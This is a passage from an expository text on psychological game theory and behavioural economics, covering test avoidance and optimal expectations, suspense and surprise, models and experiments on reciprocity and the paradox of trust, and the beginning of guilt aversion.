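On the left side she picks the best action a for each state s, and on the right side she picks one action for all states. The left side is at least as large because she can always ignore the result when she chooses. But the result still affects her feelings. With f = −100p², the test raises her expected payoff from the decision by 30 and her expected dread by 25, so she takes it. If the wrong choice lowered her payoff by less than 50, she would refuse the test.

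A redesigned test can frighten her less. Schweizer and Szech (2018), in *Optimal Revelation of Life-Changing Information*, found that the best test for such a patient has two possible results. The good result proves that she will stay healthy. The bad result raises the probability of illness but leaves some hope, because some healthy people get it too. In the retirement example, if a third of healthy people get a false alarm, a bad result means a 75% chance of illness, and she retires when she gets one.

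| | Average feeling | Average cost of a wrong decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | −25 | −30 | −55 |
| Accurate test | −50 | 0 | −50 |
| Test with false alarms | −37.5 | −10 | −47.5 |

*Information Greenhouse* (2024) studies the related problem of how a doctor can disclose information to persuade a patient who avoids testing to accept a test, with the aim of maximising the patient's chance of survival. It leaves out payments and nudges because doctors usually influence patients by talking to them.

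### The doctor and the anxious patient

These designs work only if the patient believes the doctor will stick to them, and a kind doctor may not be able to. Suppose a patient's feeling is f = −100p², where p is the probability he gives to bad news, and he starts with p = 1/2. The doctor has seen the result and cares only about how the patient feels. The patient has no decision to make, so he would be better off if the doctor always kept quiet. His feeling would then be −25, compared with an average of −50 if the doctor always told him.

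But when the result is good, telling the patient lifts him from −25 to 0, so the doctor tells him. A patient who understands this takes silence as bad news, so he ends up fully informed either way and averages −50. Silence can spare him distress only if the doctor might have another reason for it. Suppose there is an even chance that the result hasn't come back. The doctor still passes on good news, but a patient who hears nothing now puts the probability of illness at two-thirds and feels about −44. That is better than the −100 he would feel on hearing bad news, so the doctor withholds bad news, and the patient averages −33.

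Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, asked how much a policy maker should tell an ill-informed citizen whose beliefs affect his utility. They combined their 2001 theory with the 1989 theory of psychological games, since what the citizen feels depends on how he interprets the policy maker's behaviour. They also showed that a utility function inferred from choices in the standard way cannot answer the question. One difficulty is that nobody can ask a patient whether he would like to remain ignorant of a bad result without revealing that he has one.

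Fear of testing also affects other people's health. Caplin's web page *Anticipatory Utility* describes a paper on AIDS policy that models this fear and presents a mechanism designed to encourage testing and slow the spread of the disease.

### Suspense and surprise

Some people pay to be kept waiting. Caplin and Leahy observed that a fan might bet on her favourite team to make the match more suspenseful. Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, developed this into a theory of entertainment, in which novelists, casinos and sports leagues sell changes in beliefs. Let μ_t(ω) be the probability the audience gives to outcome ω at time t. Over T periods, their two utilities are

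Suspense = Σ_t u( E_t Σ_ω [μ_{t+1}(ω) − μ_t(ω)]² )

Surprise = Σ_t u( Σ_ω [μ_t(ω) − μ_{t−1}(ω)]² )

The function u is increasing and concave, with u(0) = 0, and is a square root in the main case. A moment is suspenseful if beliefs are likely to move a lot in the next period, and surprising if they have just moved a lot.

If two evenly matched teams play and nobody learns anything about the winner until a coin toss at the end, total suspense is √0.5, or about 0.71. Spreading the same information over four quarters can double it to 1.41. Because u is concave, total suspense is highest when every quarter is equally suspenseful.

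| Quarter | Favourite's chance before | Favourite's chance after, if there is no upset | Probability of an upset | Former favourite's chance after an upset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 75% | no favourite yet | no favourite yet |
| Second | 75% | 85% | 15% | 15% |
| Third | 85% | 93% | 9% | 7% |
| Fourth | 93% | 100% | 7% | 0% |

In a suspense-optimal match, upsets get rarer and bigger as the match goes on. Nobody knows who has won until the end, but the teams are never level after the first quarter. Ely and colleagues conclude that most existing sports can't be suspense-optimal. In football, for instance, a late equaliser makes the teams level again.

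In a match with two halves, suspense is greatest if the half-time favourite has an 85% chance of winning, while surprise is greatest if she has a 75% chance. Over many periods, the surprise-maximising plan moves beliefs only slightly each time, lets uncertainty rise as well as fall, and sometimes reveals the result early. A mystery writer following such a plan would be tempted to abandon it whenever it required her to reveal the murderer halfway through the book. If readers foresee this, the plan fails. In 1996 John Geanakoplos found a stronger version of this problem in the old puzzle of a judge who wants to hang a prisoner on a day he doesn't expect. If the judge can't commit to a random date, no surprise is possible in equilibrium.

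*Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) tested the suspense formula with a game based on blackjack, which let the experimenters produce many different patterns of suspense. The formula explained the subjects' feelings well.

Suspense and anxiety both come from uncertainty. Ely and colleagues suggest that which one people feel depends on how much is at stake. A spectator with no interest in the result feels little suspense, and a person awaiting the outcome of surgery is too anxious to be entertained. The paper's formulas leave out the stakes, so the formulas apply to people who care about the outcome, but not too much.

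### Who takes the test

Huntington's disease provides some of the best evidence on fear of bad news. It is an inherited degenerative illness that usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50 and leads to death about 20 years later. A child of a parent with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene. Everyone with the gene eventually falls ill, and there is no cure. Since 1993 a blood test has been able to show for certain whether someone carries the gene. The laboratory charges $200 to $300, and the consultations most centres require may double the total.

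*Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) used records of 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada, none of whom had taken the test when they joined the study. Over ten years, about 7% took it, and only about 5% did so before showing any symptoms. Excluding people who had already been tested might have lowered these figures, but they are close to those for the at-risk population as a whole.

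Money and time don't seem to explain why people avoid testing. Only 20% of participants called the expense an important reason for not testing, and 8% the time it takes, while 60% said they preferred living with uncertainty. Testing before symptoms was only slightly more common in Canada, at 7% compared with 5%, although Canadians don't have to fear losing their health insurance. In a second study, 75% of those who noticed symptoms without having been tested then took the test for confirmation, when it could no longer tell them anything new. In Malawi, Rebecca Thornton found in 2008 that 20% of people didn't collect their HIV results even when offered money to do so.

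In laboratory experiments published in 2017, Ananda Ganguly and Joshua Tasoff let subjects pay to learn the result of a lottery early, although knowing it early was of no use to them. The larger the prize, the more of them paid. Other subjects could pay to avoid a test for one of two herpes viruses, and were three times as likely to avoid the test for the more feared one. So whether people want information depends on what they might learn. The formula with f(p) can fit these results if f is convex for prizes and concave for frightening illnesses, but the theory doesn't require those shapes.

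### Disliking bad news or disbelieving it

A person with a concave f avoids the test but knows her odds. Many people in the Huntington's study did not know theirs. Investigators regularly examined participants for signs of the disease, without telling them the results. As the true probability of carrying the gene rose from 50% to nearly 100%, the average probability participants reported rose only from about 40% to just over 50%. Among untested people whose signs the investigators considered unmistakable, 11% said there was no chance that they carried the gene.

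Their behaviour was even more optimistic. People who knew they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as those who knew they didn't. People who were unsure retired at the same rate as those who knew they didn't carry it, and this was largely true even when their symptoms implied a risk above 90%.

Oster and colleagues explain this with the theory of optimal expectations, which Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker proposed in 2005. An untested person can hold any belief b about her risk, but must then act on it. She does best with the belief that maximises

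δ · E[u(a, s) | b] + E[u(a, s) | p]

The first term, with weight δ, is her pleasure in looking forward to a future she judges by her belief b. The second is her actual expected payoff, given the true probability p. Being healthy is worth 1 and being ill 0, and the wrong action lowers her payoff by a further 0.8, say. With δ = 0.7 and p = ½, her options compare as follows.

| | Anticipation | Real outcome, on average | Total |
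|---|---|---|---|
| Untested, with accurate beliefs | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Untested, and sure she is healthy | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Tested | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

If she had to hold accurate beliefs, the test would be worth 0.68 to her. Since she can fool herself, it is worth 0.05, so a small inconvenience is enough to put her off. She lives as if healthy until her risk, p, reaches about 89%, and over that range the value of the test rises with her risk, at 0.1p. This matches the finding that people with more symptoms were more likely to get tested. If δ were above 0.8, she would never take the test. The theory doesn't require anyone to choose a belief deliberately, since overlooking symptoms would have the same effect.

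Standard theory can explain why people with a 90% risk of disease live as if healthy only if, for example, retiring too early is at least nine times as bad as retiring too late. When Oster and colleagues asked 300 members of the public which they would prefer, half chose too early and half too late. Botond Kőszegi's 2003 model, in which patients have accurate beliefs but dislike information, needs the same imbalance and can't explain patients' optimistic answers. Guy Mayraz's model of wishful thinking fits the data almost as well as optimal expectations. Oster and colleagues published a corrigendum in 2016.

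The theory fits people's behavior better than their stated beliefs. If both mistakes are equally bad, it predicts that an untested person will either be certain she is healthy or put her risk at exactly one half. The average beliefs instead suggest mild optimism at low risk and a failure to adjust as symptoms appeared. The model also makes the strange assumption that she uses the true odds to decide about the test and then believes something else. And because the study had no random assignment, people who say they are certain may differ from the others in more than their beliefs.

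*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 1,714 participants had to identify patterns, some of which could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. Participants were less likely to identify a pattern correctly when it threatened them, and this bias was stronger when the evidence was ambiguous. Dislike of bad news can't explain this result unless it also distorts beliefs.

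However, two of the findings are hard to reconcile with optimal expectations. If people weighed the comfort of a false belief against the harm of being wrong, paying them more for accuracy should always have made them more realistic, but it did so only when more mental effort could make the evidence clearer. If they enjoyed looking forward to good things, they should also have seen too many patterns that promised money, but Engelmann and colleagues found no wishful thinking about gains. Hope, at least for small sums, does not seem to distort beliefs as fear does.

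The two explanations also lead to different advice. Oster and colleagues argue that people who avoid the Huntington's test are not making a mistake, because they are better off by their own standards, so doctors should take care not to reveal a person's status by accident. For diseases such as HIV, where untested people endanger others, the researchers expect cheaper tests to achieve little and would instead emphasise what people could do differently once they knew their status. This advice is sound if people have, in some sense, weighed the risk. A patient whose fear has made her misread her symptoms has misjudged the risk, so she first needs clearer evidence.

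## Reciprocity and fairness

Reciprocity is the wish to return kindness with kindness and harm with harm. Unlike regret, disappointment and dread, which come from what a person expects for herself, it comes from what she thinks other people meant to do to her. Whether someone meant to help her depends on what he expected his action to cause, so a model of reciprocity has to include his beliefs.

### When an act is kind

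Battigalli and Dufwenberg use a game form to show that the same act can be kind or unkind, depending on what the person doing it expects. Two players have $5 each. Player 1 can keep things as they are or pass control of the $10 to player 2. If he passes, she either takes, which leaves him with $1 and her with $9, or gives, which leaves him with $9 and her with $1. If player 1 expects her to take, he intends her to have $9 instead of $5, so passing is kind. If he expects her to give, he intends her to have $1 instead of $5, so passing is unkind.

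Kindness also depends on what else a person could have done. In *Modelling Kindness*, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2018) consider a man who gives himself and a woman $1 each. He is kind if his alternative was to take $3 and leave her with nothing, but unkind if it was to give her $3 and leave himself with nothing. If he had no alternative, he is neither kind nor unkind.

### Rabin's fairness equilibrium

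Rabin put both ideas into a formula in 1993. Once player i has a belief about what the other player, j, will do, each of his options leads to a payoff for him and a payoff for her. His kindness to her is

f_i = (π_j − π_j^e) / (π_j^max − π_j^min)

Here π_j is the payoff he expects to give her, and π_j^max and π_j^min are the most and the least he could give her. The equitable payoff, π_j^e, is the midpoint between π_j^max and the least he could give her without waste. An option is wasteful if another would make one of them better off and neither worse off. Kindness ranges from −1 to ½ and is zero if he can't affect her payoff.

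Player i maximises

U_i = π_i + f̃_j · (1 + f_i)

where f̃_j is how kind he thinks she is being to him. If f̃_j is positive, he gains utility by being kinder to her, and if it is negative, he gains by being less kind. The 1 in the bracket means that her unkindness lowers his utility unless he takes the fullest possible revenge. In a fairness equilibrium, each player's strategy maximises this utility and everyone's beliefs are correct.

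The formula has a surprising effect in the battle of the sexes, a standard game about a couple's evening out. Ann prefers opera and Bob prefers boxing, but each would rather go out together than alone. The table gives Ann's payoff first, and X sets the size of the stakes.

| | Bob goes to the opera | Bob goes to the boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes to the opera | 2X, X | 0, 0 |
| Ann goes to the boxing | 0, 0 | X, 2X |

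Suppose Ann goes to the opera, Bob goes to the boxing, and each expected this of the other. Bob gave up X to deny Ann the 2X she would have had if he had joined her, so his kindness to her is −1. If she stays at the opera, she does the same to him, and her utility is 0 − 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. If she joins him, her kindness is 0, because joining him is her only option that avoids waste, and her utility is X − 1 × (1 + 0) = X − 1. She therefore stays at the opera if X is below 1, and by the same reasoning he stays at the boxing. With X = 0.5, each gives up 50 cents to deny the other a dollar. If X is below 0.5, there is also an equilibrium in which Ann sits alone at the boxing and Bob sits alone at the opera.

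Reciprocity can also make people help each other. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 4X, mutual defection pays each X, and a lone defector gets 6X while the cooperator gets nothing. If each player expects the other to cooperate, each sees the other as kind (f = ½). Cooperating is then worth 4X + ½ × 1.5 and defecting 6X + ½ × 0.5, so they cooperate if X is below ¼. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, at any X. Plain altruism can't produce both equilibria, because an altruist who would give up 2X to give a cooperator 4X would also give up X to give a defector 5X. If the rules forced one player to cooperate, the other would not see her cooperation as kind and would defect.

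Because kindness stays between −1 and ½ whatever the stakes, money dominates when the stakes are large. Rabin also proved that every game has at least one equilibrium in which nobody is kind. In his model, a player may gain materially by being mean to someone kind, but never by being kind, because kindness always lowers the giver's own payoff.

### Reciprocity when people take turns

Rabin's theory covers two players who move at the same time, and it can go wrong when they take turns. Suppose a firm chooses a high or low wage, and the worker sees the wage and then works hard or slacks. The table gives the firm's payoff first.

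| | Worker works hard | Worker slacks |
|---|---|---|
| High wage | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Low wage | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the worker cares enough about reciprocity, then in one equilibrium of the 1993 theory she plans to work hard even for a low wage. She thinks the firm is kind because she expects the high wage, and the theory leaves out how she would feel if the firm paid her the low one. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, solved this problem by having players reassess each other's kindness at every point in the game and treat every move as deliberate.

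In their theory, player i's utility is

u_i = π_i + θ_i · κ_ij · κ_ji

κ_ij is i's kindness to j, and κ_ji is j's kindness to i, which i has to guess. The kindness κ_ij is the payoff that i expects to give j, minus the midpoint between the most and the least that i could have given. The product is positive when the two kindnesses have the same sign, so answering like with like adds to utility. With more than two players, each of the others contributes a product of this kind. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger saw no deep reason to use the midpoint instead of some other value in between, but chose it because it was simple.

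We can now solve the game in which player 1 keeps $5 each or passes. Let p be the probability he gives to her taking the money. If he passes, he expects her to get 9p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 8p. If he keeps, she gets 5. The midpoint is 3 + 4p, so the kindness of passing is 4p − 2. Her own kindness is easier to work out, because she determines his payoff outright. She can give him 1 or 9, the midpoint is 5, and so taking has a kindness of −4 and giving a kindness of 4. With her sensitivity θ, her utilities are

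taking: 9 − 4θ(4p − 2)

giving: 1 + 4θ(4p − 2)

She gives if θ(4p − 2) is greater than 1. The table shows her utilities for θ = 1.

| Player 1's probability that she takes | Kindness of passing | Her utility if she takes | Her utility if she gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 17 | −7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

If she is certain to take and player 1 knows it, p is 1. Passing is then as kind as it can be, and she wants to give. If she is certain to give, p is 0. Passing is then unkind, and she wants to take. So when θ is above ½, the game has no pure equilibrium. She is willing to do either only if θ(4p − 2) = 1, which means

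p = ½ + 1/(4θ)

In the mixed equilibrium, player 2 takes 75% of the time at θ = 1 and 55% of the time at θ = 5. If θ is below ½, the reciprocity term is too weak to outweigh the $8 she loses by giving, so she always takes. A player 1 who cares only about money expects 5 − 2/θ dollars from passing in the mixed equilibrium, so he keeps the $5.

An inequity-averse player 2 would take at any p, since she dislikes being behind at least as much as being ahead. A guilt-averse player 2 would be more willing to give if player 1 expected it, so she would respond to p in the opposite way to a reciprocal player 2.

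In the wage game, by the same calculation, the worker repays a high wage with hard work if θ(2 − q) is greater than 1, where q is the probability the firm assigned to her working hard. A firm that was sure she would work hard meant her to get 1, and one that expected her to slack meant her to get 2, so the firm is less kind the more effort it expected. If θ is above 1, she works hard for a high wage whatever the firm expected. She does so with probability 2 − 1/θ if θ is between ½ and 1, and never does if θ is below ½. She always slacks on a low wage. If the firm is also very reciprocal, there is a second, hostile equilibrium, in which it pays a low wage because it thinks she expects one and plans to slack.

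Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger also found that when players take turns, a game need not have the unkind equilibrium that Rabin found in every game he covered. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue, and continuing costs the mover $1 and gives the other player $2. Selfish players stop at once. But if the game has an even number of moves, M, and the second player's sensitivity to reciprocity, θ, is above 2/M, the only equilibrium is for both to continue to the end. By the last move, the first player has done the second so many favours that the second wants to repay them. The threshold for θ falls as the game gets longer.

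Unlike Rabin, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger don't divide kindness by the range of possible payoffs, so the reciprocity term is in dollars squared. Doubling every payoff in the game above halves the θ needed to make player 2 willing to give, so raising the stakes makes reciprocity more important instead of less. They suggest taking the square root of the product, keeping its sign, to estimate θ from games with different stakes.

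### Refusing an unfair offer

Economists often use a small version of the ultimatum game to compare reciprocity with inequity aversion. Player 1 can either split $10 equally, which ends the game, or propose keeping $9 and giving player 2 $1. Player 2 can then accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing.

Let p now be the probability player 1 gives to a refusal. If he claims $9, he expects player 2 to get 1 − p dollars, when he could have given her $5. His kindness is half the difference, −(2 + p/2), which is negative for any p. Refusing costs him $9 and her $1, so she refuses if 9θ(2 + p/2) is greater than 1. Her sensitivity θ must be above about 0.056 if he was sure she would accept, and above about 0.044 if he was sure she would refuse.

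An inequity-averse player 2 with the formula of Fehr and Schmidt gets 1 − 8α from accepting, so she refuses if α is above ⅛. Both theories can therefore explain a refusal. They differ when player 1's alternative changes:

| Player 1's alternative to $9 for himself and $1 for her | Reciprocal player 2 (θ = 0.1) | Inequity-averse player 2 (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| $5 each | refuses | refuses |
| None | accepts | refuses |
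| $10 for himself, nothing for her | accepts | refuses |

If player 1 has no alternative to offering $1, the offer can't be unkind, and if he could have kept everything, it is kind. Under inequity aversion, the alternative doesn't matter, because the payoffs are $9 and $1 in every case.

The two theories also differ in what they predict player 1 might do. An inequity-averse or selfish player 1 who expects a refusal splits the money equally. A reciprocal one might claim the $9 anyway, in what Battigalli and Dufwenberg call a "street fight". If he thinks she expects him to claim it and plans to refuse, he believes she intends to cost him $9, and he is willing to give up his own $5 to stop her from getting $5. By our calculation, his θ must be above 1/9 for this to happen.

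### Experiments on intentions

In 2003, Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested how the proposer's alternative affects responders' decisions. In each of their games, the proposer divided 10 points by choosing between two options. One was always to keep 8 and offer 2, and the other varied from game to game. Responders decided in advance whether they would accept each possible offer. The table also gives the kindness of the 8–2 offer, calculated with the 2004 formula for a proposer who expects responders to accept.

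| Proposer's other option (own points first) | Kindness of the 8–2 offer | Responders who refused the 8–2 offer |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | −1.5 | 44% |
| 2–8 | −3 | 27% |
| 8–2 again | 0 | 18% |
| 10–0 | 1 | 9% |

If only the division of money mattered, the refusal rate would be the same in all four rows. The fivefold difference between the first row and the last is strong evidence that intentions matter. But the formula doesn't fit the results exactly. It predicts no refusals in the last two rows, where 18% and 9% of responders refused, so some people do seem to dislike the inequality itself. It also implies that the 8–2 offer was most unkind when the alternative was 2–8, yet fewer people refused it then than when the alternative was 5–5. Responders apparently didn't blame a proposer much for being unwilling to keep only 2.

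Other experiments took the choice away from the person who benefits. Sally Blount found in 1995 that people would accept smaller offers if a random device had chosen the offer. In 2008 Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher let first movers give points to second movers or take points from them, and second movers could then reward or punish them. When dice decided the first move, second movers responded much less. James Cox and colleagues reported in 2017 that people respond more strongly to someone who actively helps or harms them than to someone who fails to prevent harm or to be kind.

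None of these experiments measured beliefs, which are the theory's distinguishing feature. Dhaene and Bouckaert measured them in two games in *Sequential Reciprocity in Two-Player, Two-Stage Games* (2007, published in a journal in 2010). One was a prisoner's dilemma in which players took turns. Mutual cooperation paid 6 euros each, mutual defection paid 2 each, and a lone defector got 8 while the cooperator got nothing. Before playing, the 132 students in Antwerp reported their beliefs. First movers estimated how many second movers would cooperate after cooperation and how many would defect after defection, and guessed what second movers expected of them. Second movers answered matching questions. Each answer within 5 percentage points of the truth earned 3 euros.

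From these answers, Dhaene and Bouckaert worked out which action earned each subject more money and which gave more utility from reciprocity. A person who maximises a sum of the two will never choose an action that is worse on both counts, whatever her θ. About 80% of first movers and every second mover passed this test. The results were the same in the other game, a mini ultimatum game with offers of 70–30 and 50–50. The first movers who failed were almost always too generous. In the mini ultimatum game, 40% of those for whom 70–30 was better on both counts offered an equal split.

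The perfect score for second movers is weak evidence for reciprocity, because they could fail only by cooperating after a defection. After a cooperative first move, either choice passes, since defecting earns more money and cooperating satisfies reciprocity. The score therefore shows only that nobody rewarded a defector, which inequity aversion and plain self-interest also predict. In the mini ultimatum game, a responder to the 70–30 offer likewise passes whether she accepts or refuses. First movers face a harder test, and a fifth of them failed it by being too kind, which suggests that these players had other motives, such as altruism or a taste for equality.

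Beliefs varied widely from person to person, but in the prisoner's dilemma the average belief was close to what people did, even though everyone played only once. Average behaviour and beliefs fitted an equilibrium of the 2004 theory in that game but not in the mini ultimatum game, where first movers overestimated how often responders would refuse.

*Pay It Forward* (Chuan and Zhang, 2025) extends the theory to kindness between strangers by combining altruism, inequity aversion and indirect reciprocity in one psychological game. Indirect reciprocity means passing a kindness on to a third person. The 2004 formula leaves this out because it multiplies a player's kindness to another person by that person's kindness to the player. In the experiment, subjects could give to a stranger, in some cases after receiving a gift from someone else. Altruism and indirect reciprocity increased giving, while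 inequity aversion reduced it.

Some evidence suggests that kindness is only part of what looks like reciprocity. According to Capraro and colleagues, responders in one experiment turned down ultimatum offers more often when the option was labelled "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it was labelled "reducing the proposer's payoff", although intentions and payoffs were the same under both labels. Malmendier et al. (2020) argue in *Rethinking Reciprocity* that economists have not agreed on a motive for reciprocity. Their experiment let people avoid having to respond to someone, and they concluded that studies which ignore social pressure overstate how much people care about fairness. Anger could also explain refused offers, because it can make people want to hurt others whether or not those people meant harm.

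### How bad options distort the midpoint

The midpoint creates a problem when a player has an absurd option. Suppose player 1 in the mini ultimatum game could also set off a bomb that costs both players $100. If the midpoint included this option, it would fall halfway between 5 and −100, at −47.5. Claiming $9 and offering $1 would then have a kindness of 48.5, even though not setting off the bomb doesn't make player 1 generous.

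All the main versions of the theory therefore exclude wasteful options from the calculation of the least a player could have given. Lecture slides from Bocconi University (2025) still define kindness this way. The definition of wasteful differs between versions. For Rabin, an option is wasteful if another is better for both players given what the chooser expects the other player to do. For Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, it is wasteful only if some other option is at least as good for both players whatever the other player does, and better in some cases.

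Their rule can fail. Suppose that after a bomb costing both players $1,000, player 2 could choose to lose $2,000 so that player 1 gets $2, the most he can get in the game. The bomb no longer counts as wasteful, because it might turn out well for player 1, so it lowers the midpoint again. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger accept this, reasoning that a player who gives up his chance of the best possible payoff is arguably being kind. It is hard to agree, since player 2 has no reason to make such a sacrifice.

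The formula also predicts behaviour poorly when punishment is cheap. Because utility is linear in kindness, a player who can harm someone at no cost to herself should respond to the slightest unkindness with as much harm as possible. Nicklisch and Wolff (2012) found that most people don't, even when extra punishment costs almost nothing. As a result, a θ estimated in an experiment where punishment is expensive can't predict behaviour where it is cheap.

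### The paradox of trust

A more serious objection concerns trust. *Reciprocity and the Paradox of Trust in psychological game theory* (Isoni and Sugden, 2018) uses a version of the trust game in which player 1 can hold, which leaves both players with 0, or send. If he sends, player 2 can keep, which gives him −1 and her 3, or return, which gives each of them 1. It seems natural that he might trust her and that she might repay his trust. Experiments have found that second movers are more likely to return when the first mover has trusted them than when they simply choose between the two divisions.

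In Rabin's theory this can't happen in equilibrium. If player 1 is sure that she will return, he is choosing between payoffs of 0 each and 1 each. Holding would be wasteful, so sending isn't kind, and she keeps the money because she has no kindness to reciprocate. Rabin had noticed the problem in an example about business partners and suggested that a separate wish to reward trust might be needed. Isoni and Sugden imagine a worker who reasons the same way about a generous wage. She thinks her employer raised it out of self-interest, to make her work harder, so she may as well act out of self-interest too.

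The 2004 theory avoids the paradox because its test for wasteful choices does not depend on player 1's expectations. If player 2 would keep, player 1 does better by holding than by sending, so holding stays in the calculation. If he is sure she will return, the midpoint is ½ and sending has a kindness of ½. Returning is then worth 1 + θ/2 to her and keeping 3 − θ/2, so she returns if θ is above 2.

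Isoni and Sugden replied that this rule gives strange answers in other games. They changed only what happens if player 2 keeps:

| Payoffs if player 2 keeps (player 1's first) | Kindness of sending, 2004 rule | Kindness of sending, revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 3 | ½ | ½ |
| ½, −½ | ½ | 0 |
| ½, ½ | 0 | 0 |

In the second and third games, player 1 gains by sending whatever player 2 does, and player 2 has every reason to return. Yet under the 2004 rule, sending is kind in the second game but not in the third, even though player 2 gets more from keeping in the third game than in the second.

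Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger conceded the flaw and published a revised rule in 2019. An option now counts as wasteful if another option is never worse for the chooser himself and sometimes better. Holding is wasteful in the second and third games, so sending is not kind in either. In the original game, sending can cost player 1 a dollar, so holding is not wasteful and sending is still kind.

They also argued that an act can be kind even if the person expects to gain from it. Friends are no less kind to us because they expect to keep enjoying our company. Under Rabin's rule, a small change in beliefs can change kindness abruptly. In the wage game, suppose the firm is certain that a low wage would make the worker slack. If it thinks a high wage has slightly less than an even chance of making her work hard, paying it has a kindness of about 0.75 (leaving out Rabin's division by the range). If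 it thinks the chance is slightly more than even, the kindness drops to 0, though the worker would hardly notice the difference. They added that a firm that unexpectedly pays a low wage has shown that it isn't following the equilibrium, so the worker shouldn't judge that choice by the beliefs the firm would have held in equilibrium.

These are good reasons to prefer their rule to Rabin's, but they don't refute Isoni and Sugden's main argument, that trust is not a kind of kindness. In their view, a kind act is a gift, while someone who trusts another person starts something from which he expects both to benefit. Player 2 then returns the money to play her part in a joint project, and player 1's expectation of gain doesn't undermine that motive. They call the motive reciprocal cooperation and base it on Sugden's 1984 model of contributions to public goods, in which people feel obliged to contribute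 if others do. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2023) continue this work in *Voluntary Interaction and the Principle of Mutual Benefit* and point out that most theories of social preferences rest on observations of interactions that people did not enter voluntarily.

Falk and Fischbacher proposed a model in 2006 that combines reciprocity with a concern for equality. A player judges how kind someone is by comparing their two payoffs rather than using a midpoint. An outcome that gives her less than the other player is unkind, and more so if the other player had a reasonable way to give her more. This fits the refusals in the 2003 experiment better than the 2004 formula does, since some people refused the 8–2 offer even when the proposer had no alternative. But the model doesn't solve the paradox of trust. When player 1 sends and expects player 2 to return, both end up with 1, so player 2 judges him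 neither kind nor unkind and keeps the money.

### Wages, prices and disputes

The oldest economic application is to wages. George Akerlof argued in 1982 that employers pay more than they need to and workers respond by working harder than they need to, as if exchanging gifts. Experiments since 1993 have found this pattern. In interviews Truman Bewley published in 1999, managers said they avoid cutting wages in a recession because it would damage morale. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger used their theory to explain why employers hesitate to hire people who offer to work for less than the going wage: badly paid workers may see the firm as unkind and do less. Nick Netzer and Armin Schmutzler studied gift exchange in 2014 using Rabin's rule about waste. In the wage game, a firm that cares only about profit can set off an exchange of gifts under the 2004 rule but not under Rabin's.

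Rabin applied his theory to a monopolist who sells an item that costs c to make and is worth v to the buyer. A buyer who thinks a price unfair may refuse to pay it even if the item is worth more to her. The highest price at which they can trade in a fairness equilibrium is

(2v² − 2cv + c) / (1 + 2v − 2c)

If v is 1 and c is 0, the highest price the buyer will pay is about 0.67, while a selfish buyer would pay up to 1. If c rises to 0.5, she will pay up to 0.75, so she accepts a higher price from a seller with higher costs. Surveys of customers have found the same attitude. If v is 10 and c is 0, she will pay up to 9.52, because she would lose more by refusing.

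In a hold-up problem, one person may not invest in a joint project because the other can claim most of the proceeds afterwards. Suppose Ann can keep $3 or invest it with Bob, who can then propose to split $10 equally or to take $9 of it. If Ann is selfish, she would accept $1, so Bob would take $9 and she wouldn't invest. If she would rather destroy the proceeds than let him have $9, he would split the money and she would invest. Her taste for revenge doesn't help her if Bob holds the money, because then she can't destroy it.

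Dufwenberg, Alec Smith and Matt Van Essen worked out this difference in 2013, using a version of the theory in which players return unkindness but not kindness. They then ran an experiment, and the results supported their predictions. Battigalli (2020), in *Reciprocity*, presents the experiment to students as a test of negative reciprocity.

Mechanism design is the study of how to choose rules, such as those of an auction or a vote, that lead people to a desired result. Rules that work for selfish people may fail if some participants want to reward or punish others. Felix Bierbrauer and Nick Netzer showed in 2016 that a designer who doesn't know how reciprocal participants are can avoid this problem by choosing rules under which nobody's choice affects what others get on average. Then nobody can be kind or unkind, so every reciprocity term is zero and people behave as if they were selfish.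 A designer who knows how reciprocal people are can achieve more, partly by adding options that nobody will choose but that change how kind the other options seem. This uses the same dependence on unused options that critics of the midpoint object to.

Voters' reciprocity toward foreign governments may also affect trade policy. Paola Conconi and colleagues found in 2017 that American presidents were more likely to file disputes at the World Trade Organization in the year before they sought re-election, and that these disputes tended to involve industries important in swing states. In their model, voters who believe another country has treated them unfairly will support a president who retaliates, even if retaliation brings them no material benefit. The pattern also fits a simpler explanation, that presidents file disputes to win the votes of people whose jobs are at stake.

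## Guilt and trust

While a reciprocal person responds to what others meant to do to her, a guilt-averse person responds to what others expected of her, like the taxi passenger who tipped because the driver was counting on it. Economists have studied guilt mostly in situations where one person has to trust another.

### Letting someone down

Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, gave a formula for guilt that applies to games in general. In what they call simple guilt, player i's utility is

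u_i = π_i − θ_i · max(E_j[π_j] − π_j, 0)

Here E_j[π_j] is the payoff that player j expected before play began, and θ_i is i's sensitivity to guilt. With several other players, i subtracts a term for each. The original formula counts only the part of the shortfall that i could have prevented. This restriction makes psychological sense but never changes what i does, since i can't affect the rest.

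Battigalli (2025) points out in *Trust and Guilt Aversion* that psychologists mostly study how people make amends once they feel guilty. Economists are more interested in how people act to avoid guilt. Someone who keeps his word because he expects to feel guilty otherwise is motivated by guilt he never feels.

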